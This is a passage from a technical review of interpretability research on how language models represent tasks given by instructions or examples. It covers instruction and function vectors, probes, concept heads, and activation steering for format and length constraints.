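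They conclude from this that IVs act as circuit selectors. The early layers build the vector using largely the same components for any instruction, and the vector then determines which heads in the later layers process the query. In the Egypt prompt, the vector at the colon after "city" would be more a setting that sends "Egypt" through the right part of the network than a description of capitals. They also hold that a base model's IVs can't select circuits this way until the model is instruction-tuned.

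Some of the paper's similarity scores compare the heads found for the same task when the method follows the three strongest attention links with those found when it follows only the strongest one or two. These scores do not test this account, although they may appear to support it. The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of heads active in both cases divided by the number active in either. Between one link and three, it is 0.81 to 0.91 in layers 0 and 1, but only 0.16 to 0.22 in layers 4 and 5, and 0.19 to 0.35 in the last two layers. Between two links and three, it is at least 0.64 in all of these layers. Beyond the earliest layers, which heads count as active depends heavily on whether the method follows one link or several.

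Other scores do compare tasks, though only comparatives with antonyms. At the last token of the instruction, the 1B DPO model gives:

| Attention links followed per head | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The tasks differ more in the later layers in every row, as they should if the claim is right. But most of the gap in the top row disappears once the method follows a second link. With two or three links, roughly 70–80% of the heads active for either adjective task in the later layers are active for both. This much overlap is weak support for separate circuits, although following more links also activates more heads overall, which raises the similarity.

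The early layers give better evidence that the instruction's last token has a special role. With two links, the similarity between the adjective tasks in layers 0–2 of the DPO model is 0.94 at that token, 0.67 just before it and 0.54 just after it. The low value just before it is unsurprising, since the final words of the two instructions differ. The low value just after it is more informative, because the query has begun by then and is the same for both tasks.

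The divergence in later layers is also partly due to the method, which keeps paths that favour the correct answer. That answer is "hotter" for one task and "cold" for the other. Paths late in the network lead more directly to particular words, so we would expect the method to keep different paths for the two tasks even if the instruction had selected nothing. Comparing tasks that have the same answer to the same query could avoid this problem.

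The claim therefore rests on activity patterns for four tasks, mostly from the narrowest setting of the method, and on one pair of tasks with modest differences. Because the method doesn't involve interventions, it shows which heads lie on the selected paths but not what the IV causes. One could test selection by inserting the antonym IV into a prompt that asks for comparatives and seeing whether the later heads switch, or by disabling the heads that appear only for antonyms and checking that the model can still produce comparatives. Kahardipraja and colleagues provide some causal evidence for task-specific heads, since their heads for answering questions couldn't make a model translate. However, they didn't test whether a vector at the end of the instruction determines which heads the model uses.

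Memory limits restricted the path tracing to the 1B models, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues say larger ones may show more elaborate patterns. The instructions were also simple. Most were a single sentence, and all were complete before the query began. In ordinary use, many instructions come after the text they refer to, or spread over several paragraphs with conditions and exceptions. If the instruction comes last, the model has already read the text by the time it reaches the instruction's final token, so eager and just-in-time processing can't be distinguished. One extra sentence moved the peak in the flying task, so a long instruction may not have a single token from which to take the vector.

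## Probes and similarity measurements: what can be read out and what drives the answer

Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained a probe on a model's internal states, and it distinguished instructions for different tasks almost perfectly. But patching those states into another prompt raised the correct answer's rank only slightly. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar gap between what can be read out and what drives the answer in prompts that convey the task through examples. They traced this gap token by token to find where in a prompt the model has a task representation it can use.

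### Readable at most tokens, usable at few

The main experiments used base versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The 14 tasks all have short answers:

- give a word's antonym or French translation, a country's capital, or the company behind a product
- pick the first, middle or last of five words
- pick the colour, or the fruit, out of a list that also contains two animals
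- give the position of the colour, or of the fruit, in such a list
- count the colours, or the fruits, in a list of three words
- count the letters in a word

Each prompt contained between 0 and 32 examples in the "Q:" and "A:" format. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the task from the residual stream, with a separate classifier for each layer and each formatting token ("Q", the colon after it, the line break, "A" and the final colon). Once a prompt contained at least one full example, accuracy was nearly 100% at all these tokens, compared with 7% for guessing.

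The formatting tokens are the same in every task, but the words around them differ, so a classifier could succeed just by detecting that a prompt contains many country names. The researchers therefore repeated the test on nine tasks that use lists of words from the same vocabulary, and accuracy stayed high. *Steerable but Not Decodable* shows why such checks matter. A small network was trained to read an object's typical colour from a model's activations, and its ten best guesses included the right colour 82–88% of the time. A control network trained on randomly reassigned colours did at least as well, so the first result shows only that the network had learned which colours are common.

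Li and colleagues tested whether a state can also trigger the task, using Hendel and colleagues' task vectors, taken from the final colon. The vectors recovered a roughly constant share of the accuracy that the examples produced, so vectors from prompts with more examples gave higher accuracy.

The two counting tasks were exceptions. Even with 32 examples, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy in all three models, although the models got much better at counting with more examples. Counting was also among the tasks where patching the end of an instruction had almost no effect. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires a model to keep track of intermediate results, which one vector may not be able to restart. Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the vector also recovered less than half of the accuracy on translating into French and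 picking the first of five words.

When the researchers moved the state at one of the other formatting tokens ("Q", the colon after it, the line break or "A") to the same token in a bare prompt, however, accuracy stayed near zero on most tasks. In the Egypt prompt, for example, a classifier could identify the task, naming capitals, from the state at "Q", but moving that state to another prompt would not make the model name a capital. The few partial successes included naming a product's company and picking the first of five words. The researchers attributed these to answers that begin with the same token as the query.

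They describe this as two kinds of representation, an inert one that persists throughout the prompt and an active one that appears just before an answer. The two overlap. Classifiers trained without final colons identified every single-answer task at that position without error. For the simpler tasks, 40–60% of the directions that the classifiers used lay within the 20 directions along which the final-colon states varied most, compared with 10–25% for most tasks that reorder or select from lists.

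A transfer can fail even when a state contains information about the task, because the state also contains information about its own token. After "Q", the model has to predict a colon, so the state there may be a poor replacement for one that prepares the model to give an answer. In a further test, Li and colleagues moved states from other tokens to the final colon. The state from the colon after "Q" partly restored some tasks, even though the model computes it before reading the query. This may have worked because both tokens are colons, but it still means the model has some usable information about the task before the query begins.

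### Tasks with several parts

Some of the longer tasks in the study repeat one operation, such as giving antonyms for three words. Others combine different operations, so the correct answer to "opponent, iDisk" is "ally, Apple". On the combined tasks, the vector from the final colon made the models do the first part but not the rest. On some of the repeated tasks and list tasks, its effect lasted through the whole answer.

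The models appear to represent the second part only when they reach it. Li and colleagues took the state at the comma between two answers and inserted it at the comma in a new prompt. The next answer was correct 20–46% of the time, depending on the model. When they instead inserted the state from the final colon at that comma, the next answer was correct less than 0.5% of the time. Inserting the comma's state didn't help with later answers, which were correct less than 2% of the time.

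Instructions with several steps might work the same way, but the comma experiment used only examples. In the path tracing by Bigoulaeva and colleagues, the peak for the flying task's two-sentence instruction was at the end of the first sentence.

### Early or just in time?

The two research groups seem to disagree about when a model represents its task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue for eager processing of instructions, while Li and colleagues conclude that the representation a model can act on appears "just in time", at the token before the answer. Their experiments differ in almost every respect:

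| | Li and colleagues | Bigoulaeva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task given by | Up to 32 examples | An instruction |
| Token that supplies the state | Each formatting token; the final colon works best | The last token of the instruction |
| Token that receives it | Usually the same token in a bare prompt | A filler token before the query |
| Layers patched | One | One, two or three |
| Models | Gemma 3 (4B–27B) and Qwen3 (4B–14B) | OLMo-2 (1B and 7B), base and post-trained |
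| Measure | Accuracy | Reciprocal rank and logit of the answer |

The difference in measures alone could account for much of the disagreement. If a patch moves "Cairo" from 20th place to 5th, accuracy is still zero, but the reciprocal rank rises by 0.15, which is more than the best one- or two-layer patch achieved on any task in the DPO models. The same state could therefore count as an instruction vector by reciprocal rank and as inert by accuracy.

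The number of patched layers probably matters too. Patching two layers at the end of an instruction sometimes helped much more than patching either one alone. Patching several layers at once might also make the states before the query in an example prompt usable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on patching one token at one layer.

The kind of prompt may well make a difference, but these experiments can't isolate its effect. An instruction states the task outright and contains little to compare with the query. Examples show the task, and once the model has read the query, it can also look for the examples that resemble it. Condensing the examples in advance is therefore less useful.

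The choice of models is a less likely explanation. Instruction vectors had an effect in base OLMo-2 models as well as in tuned ones, so the effect doesn't require post-training. The model sizes in the two studies overlap, and Li and colleagues found much the same pattern in a second model family.

Both conclusions could also be true. A model might store part of the information about the task at the end of an instruction, or after the last example, and add the rest at the final colon. That would explain the partial transfer from the colon after "Q".

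A decisive experiment would use the same model, tasks and measure for both kinds of prompt. Each prompt would give the task as an instruction or as ten examples, followed by a full stop, a line break and the query. The researcher would block every token after the line break from attending to anything before the full stop. Information from the instruction or examples could then reach the answer only through the full stop and the line break. Later tokens could still attend to these two at every layer, so the result wouldn't depend on picking the right layer to patch.

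Accuracy close to normal would mean that the model had condensed the task early, while a fall to the level of the bare query would mean that it normally goes back to the text. If accuracy held up for instructions but not for examples, the kind of prompt would explain the disagreement. If the result were the same for both, the explanation would more likely lie in the measures or the number of layers. Blocking attention to only the full stop and the line break would show whether the model needs the condensed version when it can still read the text.

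### One concept in three formats

Opiełka and colleagues compared formats instead of positions. They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories ("apple", "fruit"), cause and effect ("rain", "wet"), translation, past tense, and plurals. Each appeared in three formats, which were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, 1,050 in total. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

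Since function vectors for one concept were nearly at right angles across question types, the researchers looked for other heads that represent a concept in the same way in every format. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They then checked whether pairs with the same concept were more similar than the rest. If $v_i$ is the head's output on prompt $i$, its score is

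$$\rho\big(\cos(v_i, v_j),\; D_{ij}\big)$$

taken over all pairs of prompts. $D_{ij}$ is 1 if the two prompts share a concept and 0 if they don't, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values. The following example uses four prompts and invented similarities:

| Pair of prompts | $D$ | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
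| Plural open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Head A, which groups the prompts by concept, scores 0.83, while Head B, which groups them mainly by format, scores 0. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. It differs from a function vector only in how the researchers choose the heads.

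The two kinds of heads lie in similar layers, but the top five of each kind had no heads in common in any model. The top 100 of each kind had 28, 6, 39 and 13 heads in common in the four models, while random selection would give about 10, 2, 13 and 2, given each model's number of heads. So stable heads are more likely than others to have a causal effect.

### What a right angle means

Two function vectors at right angles can still represent the same task. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, function vectors from the same question format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, whatever their concept. Within a format, the vectors for antonyms and plurals therefore point in nearly the same direction, though the two tasks call for different answers. Most of each vector must reflect the format, and only a small part distinguishes the concepts, so comparing whole vectors across formats mainly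 compares the formats. Subtracting each format's average vector first would better show whether the part that represents the concept is shared.

Opiełka and colleagues also patched head outputs from one prompt format into another. Patching the best head from multiple-choice prompts into spoiled open-ended English ones raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points on average, and patching from French to English raised it by 41 points. Patching from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones raised it by at most 2 points. A head's output can therefore carry a task into a different format, at least in one direction, even when the vectors are nearly at right angles. The five heads with the largest effects always included some of the original function-vector heads and never any of the concept heads.

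*Steerable but Not Decodable* tests whether similar vectors are interchangeable. It covers 12 tasks, six models and eight ways of wording each task, which gives 4,032 cases where a vector from one wording is applied to another. Here a "function vector" is the average residual-stream state after examples minus the average state without them, not a sum of head outputs. Cosine similarity between the two wordings' vectors explained at most 1.1% of the variation in accuracy beyond what the task explained. In thousands of cases, the similarity was above 0.8 but accuracy with the transferred vector was below 40%. The paper also cites an experiment that found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors with the same effect on a model's behaviour.

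A low similarity between an instruction FV and a demonstration FV is therefore hard to interpret. An instruction and a list of examples look even less alike than two kinds of question, so we would expect a low similarity even if both vectors contained the same information about the task.

### Steering with concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues then added the vectors to prompts that suggest two tasks at once. Such a prompt contains three examples of, say, antonyms, then two translations into French, then a query. The models tend to continue with French, and the vector should bring them back to antonyms. For the query "salty", the larger Llama gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49%, and "sweet" a probability of 2%. Adding a vector for antonyms raised these tokens the most:

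| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su" and "dou", the beginnings of French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector carries the format of the prompts it was extracted from. When extracted from multiple-choice prompts, it makes the model output an opening bracket, as it would before the letter of an answer. The concept vector leads to the same word whichever format it was extracted from, but across all the concepts its effect was generally smaller than that of a function vector from the matching format. In a Spanish prompt, a concept vector from English examples promoted the Spanish antonym, which suggests that the vector adds the relation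 while the prompt determines the language.

Some of this stability comes from the selection, because the researchers chose concept heads whose outputs were similar across the same formats they later used to test the vectors. They also tuned the vectors' strength to work well on average across formats. A format not used in the selection would be a stricter test.

Concept vectors also had almost no effect on a query without examples. They can strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests but can't introduce one, whereas function vectors can do both. Opiełka and colleagues suggest this may be because concept heads detect the relation and function-vector heads carry it out, or because concept heads are a backup that the model seldom needs.

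All three formats give the concept through examples. The multiple-choice prompts contain the word "Instruction:", but only as a label before each question. We therefore don't know whether concept heads respond the same way to a written instruction such as "Give the opposite of this word". Adding written instructions to the similarity analysis as a fourth format would answer this. Concept heads seem a good place to look for something that instructions and examples share.

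### Text, images and instructions

Some of the evidence that different prompts lead to a common representation comes from models that also process images. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) presented six tasks to such models, specifying each with text examples, image examples or an instruction. In the task of naming a country's capital, a text example pairs "Greece" with "Athens", an image example pairs the Greek flag with "Athens", and the instruction is "The capital city of the country:". The other five tasks ask for a country's currency, an animal's Latin name, the word for its young, and the colour and flavour of a food.

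They took the task vector from the last colon and inserted it at the matching position after an image with no other information about the task. The table shows average accuracy on these image queries, with five examples:

| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Vector from text examples | Image examples in the prompt | Vector from image examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | 32% | – | – |
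| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% | 31% |

The models got at most 1% right without any task information. LLaVA can't learn from image examples. On image queries, a vector from text examples worked better than putting the examples themselves in the prompt. With the text examples in the prompt, the models often described the image or repeated part of the input instead of doing the task. They had apparently extracted the task from the text but didn't apply it to the image. On text queries, Idefics2 got 42% right with vectors from image examples, compared with 65% with vectors from text examples.

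Luo and colleagues tested instructions only on Idefics2. The instruction vector did about as well on images as the vector from five text examples when the scoring ignored capitalization. In a separate test of robustness to typing errors, instructions averaged 39% when unaltered and 35% with two pairs of letters swapped, while text examples averaged 51%. Stricter scoring may explain part of the difference between unaltered instructions and text examples, since an instruction like the one for capital cities doesn't specify how to write the answer.

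Averaging the instruction vector and the example vector raised accuracy by 18% over the example vector alone. Davidson and colleagues found a gain from adding two function vectors, but this result is somewhat better evidence that the two kinds of vector complement each other, because averaging doesn't increase the overall size of the intervention. However, averaging two noisy versions of the same vector would also help. A control that averages vectors from two separate sets of examples would measure how much.

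Luo and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of prompt lead to similar task vectors. The evidence is strongest for text and image examples, whose vectors cluster by task rather than by type of input. For instructions, the evidence is successful transfer and the words the vectors favour when converted into vocabulary scores. For capitals, the top five words include "city", "cities" and "headquarters" for both the instruction and the text examples. For currencies, the instruction vector gave no recognizable words, while the example vector gave "currency" and "dollar". Luo and colleagues do not report the cosine similarity between instruction and example vectors.

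These results are compatible with the small overlap between the heads for instructions and the heads for examples. Luo and colleagues moved the entire residual-stream state, and different heads can add similar information to it. Their transfer test shows whether the resulting state is enough to trigger a task, not which components produced it. Successful transfer also doesn't show that the two states are the same, since quite different vectors can have the same effect.

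The instruction result also bears on the timing question, because the instruction stood alone and the model computed the state at its final colon without any query. Inserting this state just before the answer was enough for the model to do the task in many cases. Bigoulaeva and colleagues got much smaller effects when they inserted a similar state before the query. But "The capital city of the country:" is an unfinished phrase, and an answer could follow its colon, whereas the instructions in the OLMo-2 experiments were mostly complete sentences ending in a full stop. Perhaps a model forms a usable task representation wherever it has to produce an answer next. Li and colleagues' results fit this idea, and one could test it by ending the same instruction with a colon or with a full stop.

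### Heads whose output names the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that instructions and examples share some attention heads. The researchers converted each head's output at the end of the prompt into vocabulary scores and checked the top ten tokens against a list of words that describe the task. For antonyms, the list includes "opposite" and "reverse". They call a head a lexical task head if at least one of its top ten tokens is on the list in at least 10% of the prompts of a given style.

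Across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical heads. For instance, head 25 in layer 16 favours "cities" after both "The capital city of Japan is" and a list of countries with their capitals. The head might have copied "city" from the instruction, but the prompt with examples contains no such word, so copying can't explain that result.

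The researchers also inserted these heads' average outputs into bare queries, scaled up by various amounts. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, restoring 10% to 90% of performance depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't restore performance on naming capitals, even though the two tasks share some heads.

The lexical heads may also help explain why some prompts work better than others. As examples were added to the prompt, accuracy rose with the number of active lexical heads or the strength of their output on 14 of the 17 tasks. Misleading examples weakened the heads for the intended task. In one prompt, the task was to name a product's maker, but one example paired the missile Hwasong-6 with "North Korea", which could also be read as its country of origin. The model then answered "America" for the Bluesmobile,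 a car made by Dodge.

The 73% describes a different set of heads from the much smaller overlap, 4 heads out of 20, that Davidson and colleagues found in the same model. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their average causal effect over many tasks. The lexical study chose heads separately for each task, by what their outputs appear to mean, and included only heads that were active on correctly answered prompts. Its threshold is also low, since one matching word among ten in a tenth of the prompts is enough. The causal tests show that the shared heads matter, but on some tasks these heads restore only a small part of performance, so the function-vector heads could still differ between instructions and examples.

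## Steering experiments with vectors taken from instructions

Most of the instructions in the experiments so far state a mapping, in which each query has a right answer. For "Map a country to its capital city", the right answer to "Egypt" is "Cairo". People also give models constraints, such as "Answer in at most three sentences", "Write only in lower case" or "Don't use the word *step*". Constraints restrict the form of a response but not its subject, so a user can add them to almost any request.

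Function-vector studies don't cover constraints such as writing in lower case, and their methods would be hard to apply to them. The CIE measures how much the probability of a correct token rises, but a lower-case response has no single correct token, and the model has to follow the constraint throughout the response. Researchers who study constraints therefore let the model write a full response and check it with a script or a second model. They usually add a vector to the residual stream at many tokens, a method they call activation steering.

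### The difference an instruction makes

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) extracted vectors for constraints on format (such as valid JSON, no commas, or a particular language), length, and which words a response must include or avoid. They used instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters), and Mistral 7B.

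For each constraint, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the constraint is there. One prompt might ask for facts about Lionel Messi, and the other for the same facts as valid JSON. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at the last token of the plain prompt in some layer, and $x_i^+$ is the same for the prompt with the constraint, the steering direction $u$ is the average difference, scaled to length 1:

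$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^+ - x_i\right), \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The last token of a chat prompt is typically a marker that opens the model's turn, so the model has read both the request and the constraint by then. A vector taken at this token differs from an IV, which comes from before the query, and from an instruction FV, which includes only the outputs of selected heads.

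For format constraints, the strength of the intervention depends on the current state $x'$:

$$c = \bar{z} - x' \cdot u$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average component along $u$ in prompts that contain the constraint. If that average is 12 and the current state's component is 5 (both numbers are invented), the researchers add $7u$. If the component is already 12, they add nothing. They do this in one layer and repeat it at every token because models tend to drift away from instructions as they write.

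They tried steering at several layers on validation prompts and kept the layer with the highest accuracy. They ruled out layers where the steered model wrote text that GPT-2 could predict too easily, which is often a sign of repetition. If no layer helped, they didn't steer. In Phi-3 without a written instruction, no layer helped for 5 of the 12 format constraints, not counting languages. For the other seven, the chosen layers ranged from layer 10 for avoiding commas to layer 28 for writing in capitals.

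### Format constraints

The format tests come from IFEval, a public set of prompts with constraints that a script can check. Without steering or a written instruction, the models satisfied about 10% of the constraints by accident, for instance by writing a short sentence that needed no comma. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, reran the experiments with the original code and got these accuracies:

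| Model | Neither | Steering only | Written instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9% | 29.0% | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6% | 39.1% | 66.8% | 79.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 19.8% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4% | 30.8% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

Stolfo and colleagues had reported somewhat lower figures for steering alone, 30.1% in Gemma 2 2B and 14.1% in Mistral. In the rerun, the vector alone produces about half of the written instruction's gain in Gemma 2 2B and about a quarter in the other models. Adding the vector to a prompt that already contains the instruction helps two of the models a lot and the other two very little.

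The averages combine very different results. Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B kept to upper or lower case more reliably with the vector alone than with the written instruction alone. But steering didn't help with the constraint that a response must end with a particular sentence. That sentence differs from prompt to prompt, and a mean difference averages out such details, so the vector can at most represent that some fixed ending is required.

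### Length and particular words

Length constraints also specify a detail, the number of sentences or words. Stolfo and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by extracting a general vector for brevity from instructions such as "The answer should be brief". They could then control length by changing how strongly they applied the vector. Asked for the plot of a film, Phi-3 wrote 324 words without steering, 228 at strength 5, 81 at strength 20, and one 23-word sentence at strength 40. When the prompt also set a limit, which ranged from one to five sentences, Phi-3 kept to every limit more often with the vector than without it.

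They also extracted vectors from instructions to write an exact number of sentences. Adding these vectors to prompts with the same instruction significantly improved accuracy for four of the five numbers. So a vector can carry some information about a number if every prompt used to extract it contains that number.

For instructions to include or avoid a word, the researchers computed a separate vector for each word, using only 20 pairs of prompts. Vectors from instructions to include a word worked as intended, but those from instructions to avoid a word often had the opposite effect. When the researchers converted the vector for avoiding "fish" into vocabulary scores, the top tokens included "fish" and "marine". A prompt that forbids a word differs from one that doesn't mention it in both the word and the prohibition, so the vector captures both, and the word can have the stronger effect.

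Subtracting the vector for including a word worked much better. In one case, Phi-3 ignored a written instruction not to use the word "step" and wrote "By following these steps". With steering, it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide". This is a practical way to suppress a word, but it is weak evidence about how a model represents "don't", because the vector came from instructions to include the word. Subtracting the inclusion vector from the exclusion vector for the same word might isolate the representation of "don't", since both vectors come from instructions that mention the word.

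Stolfo and colleagues also combined constraints. They steered Phi-3 with a format vector and the brevity vector together, and paired a vector for lower case with one for avoiding a word, applying each vector at the layer where it worked best. Compliance with both constraints improved in each test. They expect difficulties when constraints conflict.

### The cost in quality

A model can satisfy a constraint with a useless response. IFEval's script, for example, checks that a response has the required sections but not that they have any content. To measure quality separately, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write up to five yes/no questions about what a good response to each request would contain, and then answer them for the model's response. Steering lowered the quality scores about as much as adding the written instruction did. Some loss is natural in both cases, since a short response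 has less room for detail.

Some responses also failed outright. When steered towards capital letters, Phi-3 began to repeat the same few sentences. In another response, it wrongly listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the thirteen colonies that founded the United States.

Heyman and Vandeputte scored the coherence of the responses in their rerun. In Phi-3, steering reduced coherence from 92.4 to 86.5 out of 100, while the written instruction reduced it to 84.6. The losses were similar, but the written instruction produced two and a half times as much compliance as steering. The pattern was the same in Gemma 2 2B. In Mistral and Gemma 2 9B, steering reduced coherence by less than one point.

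### Building the vector from features

A mean difference combines everything that an instruction changes. *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to try to break it into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely.

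The instructions were to translate a sentence into French, Chinese or English, to summarize a text, and to include a keyword. Only the last is clearly a constraint, since translation is a mapping. He and colleagues wrote each instruction in six ways, three in English and one each in Chinese, German and Japanese, because a vector from a single wording barely worked for other wordings. They then compared 800 inputs with and without the instruction. The score of feature $j$ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active only when the instruction is present:

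$$C_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[h_{ij}^{\text{with}} > 0 \ \text{and}\ h_{ij}^{\text{without}} \leq 0\right]$$

They added the highest-scoring features to the residual stream, each at its average strength on prompts with the instruction. For French translation, one of the top features promotes "French", "France" and "Paris", and another is active on phrases such as "translated from Russian". No single feature produced a translation, however relevant it looked. Accuracy stayed near zero with fewer than five features, began to rise at about ten, peaked at 15 and fell as the number of features approached 30.

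GPT-4o-mini graded the responses. "Strict" accuracy counts those that fully follow the instruction, while "loose" accuracy also counts those that contain its keywords without following it. When steered with 15 features and given no written instruction, Gemma-2-2B-IT scored 23% strict and 64% loose accuracy on French translation. It scored 75% with the written instruction. He and colleagues conclude that steering comes close to prompting on the loose measure. But in about two thirds of the loose successes on this task, the model refers to the instruction or acts on part of it without carrying it out. For example, one response begins "French Translation: Please translate the translation into French".

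The layer the features came from may explain why. Features from the last layer, 25, worked best. With features from layer 24, loose accuracy fell to 33%, and features from layers 21 to 23 produced repetitive and irrelevant text. No attention head or MLP can process features added after the last layer, so at that token they can only make certain words more likely. Once the model has written some French words, it may well continue in French. But if "translation" gets the largest boost, the model may just repeat that word, as it did in one of the failures. Function vectors, by contrast, have little effect when added this late.

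### A direction that predicts compliance

Models often fail to follow clear instructions. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, looked for a direction in a model's representations that separates successes from failures. All their prompts contain an instruction, so the two groups don't differ in whether one is present.

A linear probe trained to predict whether the model's response would follow the instruction worked on tasks that weren't in its training data, but not on new types of instruction. Moving the representations along the probe's direction made the model follow instructions more often than random changes did, without reducing the quality of the responses. In further tests, the direction was more closely linked to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction.

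A probe could produce this pattern of generalization without detecting success itself. Suppose a model follows 90% of instructions to write in lower case but only 20% of instructions to write an exact number of words. A probe that recognizes these two types could predict compliance with them on any new task, but would have no basis for predicting compliance with a third type. Success rates in the study vary widely between types. Training a separate probe within each type would remove this confound. The steering result suggests that the direction represents more than the type of instruction, since a label for the type wouldn't obviously improve compliance.

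Even a good predictor may not be useful for monitoring. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025) found that a model's internal states help to estimate whether it has followed an instruction, but are still inadequate in more complex cases.

### Content, presence or success

A vector that improves compliance could represent the content of an instruction, the presence of one, or the model's success in following it. The vectors from Stolfo and colleagues contain some content. Those for JSON, lower case and avoiding commas form separate clusters, and the JSON vector makes an opening bracket and "json" more likely. But the content can be broader than the instruction. The top tokens for answering in Urdu include "Islam" and "Pakistan", which are associated with the language but aren't Urdu words.

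These vectors probably also represent the presence of a constraint, because only one prompt in each pair contains one. Subtracting the average vector over all constraints from each vector would remove what the vectors have in common. The features in *SAIF* may also mix an instruction's content with its presence. The 14th feature for French translation promotes "here" and "Below", which *SAIF* describes as unrelated to the instruction. But models often start their answer to a request with "Here is", so the feature could represent that someone has asked for something.

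Success in following an instruction is harder to separate from the instruction's content. Stolfo and colleagues didn't exclude prompts whose instructions the model failed to follow, and suggest that excluding them might give better vectors. Any improvement could come from a clearer representation of the constraint, or from something like the direction that Heo and colleagues found. Computing one vector from prompts where the model followed a constraint, and another from prompts where it ignored the same constraint, would show how much the two vectors differ.

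Examples could help to separate the part of a vector that represents an instruction's content from the part that represents the presence of an instruction. Three answers in lower case demonstrate the constraint without any written instruction. If the vector from these answers matched the one from "Write only in lower case", or had the same effect in other prompts, the shared part would represent the constraint itself. This would also extend the comparison between instructions and examples beyond tasks that map inputs to outputs.

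### How reliable steering is

A vector's effect can depend on details that have little to do with the instruction. *SteerCheck* (2026) summarizes evidence that steering vectors are brittle when prompts change and that their effects vary between models and methods. Whether steering succeeds can also depend on which prompt and token positions the activations come from, and the last token of the prompt is only one option. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) isolates this choice of source by keeping the method of construction, the search over layers and strengths, and the evaluation the same.

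Results are also sensitive to steering strength. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) attributes much of the loss of quality to keeping the same settings throughout a response, and proposes adjusting the strength at each step. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that each existing benchmark covers only some of the possible side effects, so a vector that passes one may still do unmeasured damage.

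On AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts for each model, simple steering scores much lower than a written prompt. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance. For Gemma 2 9B, Heyman and Vandeputte list 1.08 for prompting, 0.32 for mean differences and 0.19 for single features from a sparse autoencoder. Their own method, which learns a vector for every layer and adjusts its strength at each token, reaches 1.12, so the poor results from simple vectors don't show that steering in general is weaker than prompting.

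### Does steering work the way an instruction does?

Successful steering, like successful patching, shows that a vector is enough to produce some of the behaviour, but not that the model uses it when reading an instruction. To test whether it does, researchers could remove the vector's direction from the model's states while the written instruction is in the prompt. If compliance fell sharply and other abilities didn't suffer, that would show that the model normally needs the direction to follow the instruction.

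Heyman and Vandeputte compared how steering and instructions change a model's activations. To measure the effect of an instruction, they ran the model on the same response after prompts with and without the instruction, and subtracted the activations at each token. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations strongly at the ends of sentences and at points where the response could become more or less flattering, but very little at many other tokens.

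A constant vector makes the same change at every token. The researchers measured the mismatch as

$$E = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{instruction}} - \Delta_{\text{steering}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{instruction}} \rVert}$$

where each $\Delta$ is a change in the activations. A perfect imitation scores 0, and no steering at all scores 1. In the layer where the researchers added it, the constant vector scored above 1, so it left the activations further from their state under the instruction than doing nothing would have. In later layers the mismatch fell below 1. The model's own processing had apparently turned the constant push into something more like the effect of an instruction. The method that Stolfo and colleagues used isn't constant, but it moves every token to the same level along the direction, which is also unlike the uneven effect of the instruction.

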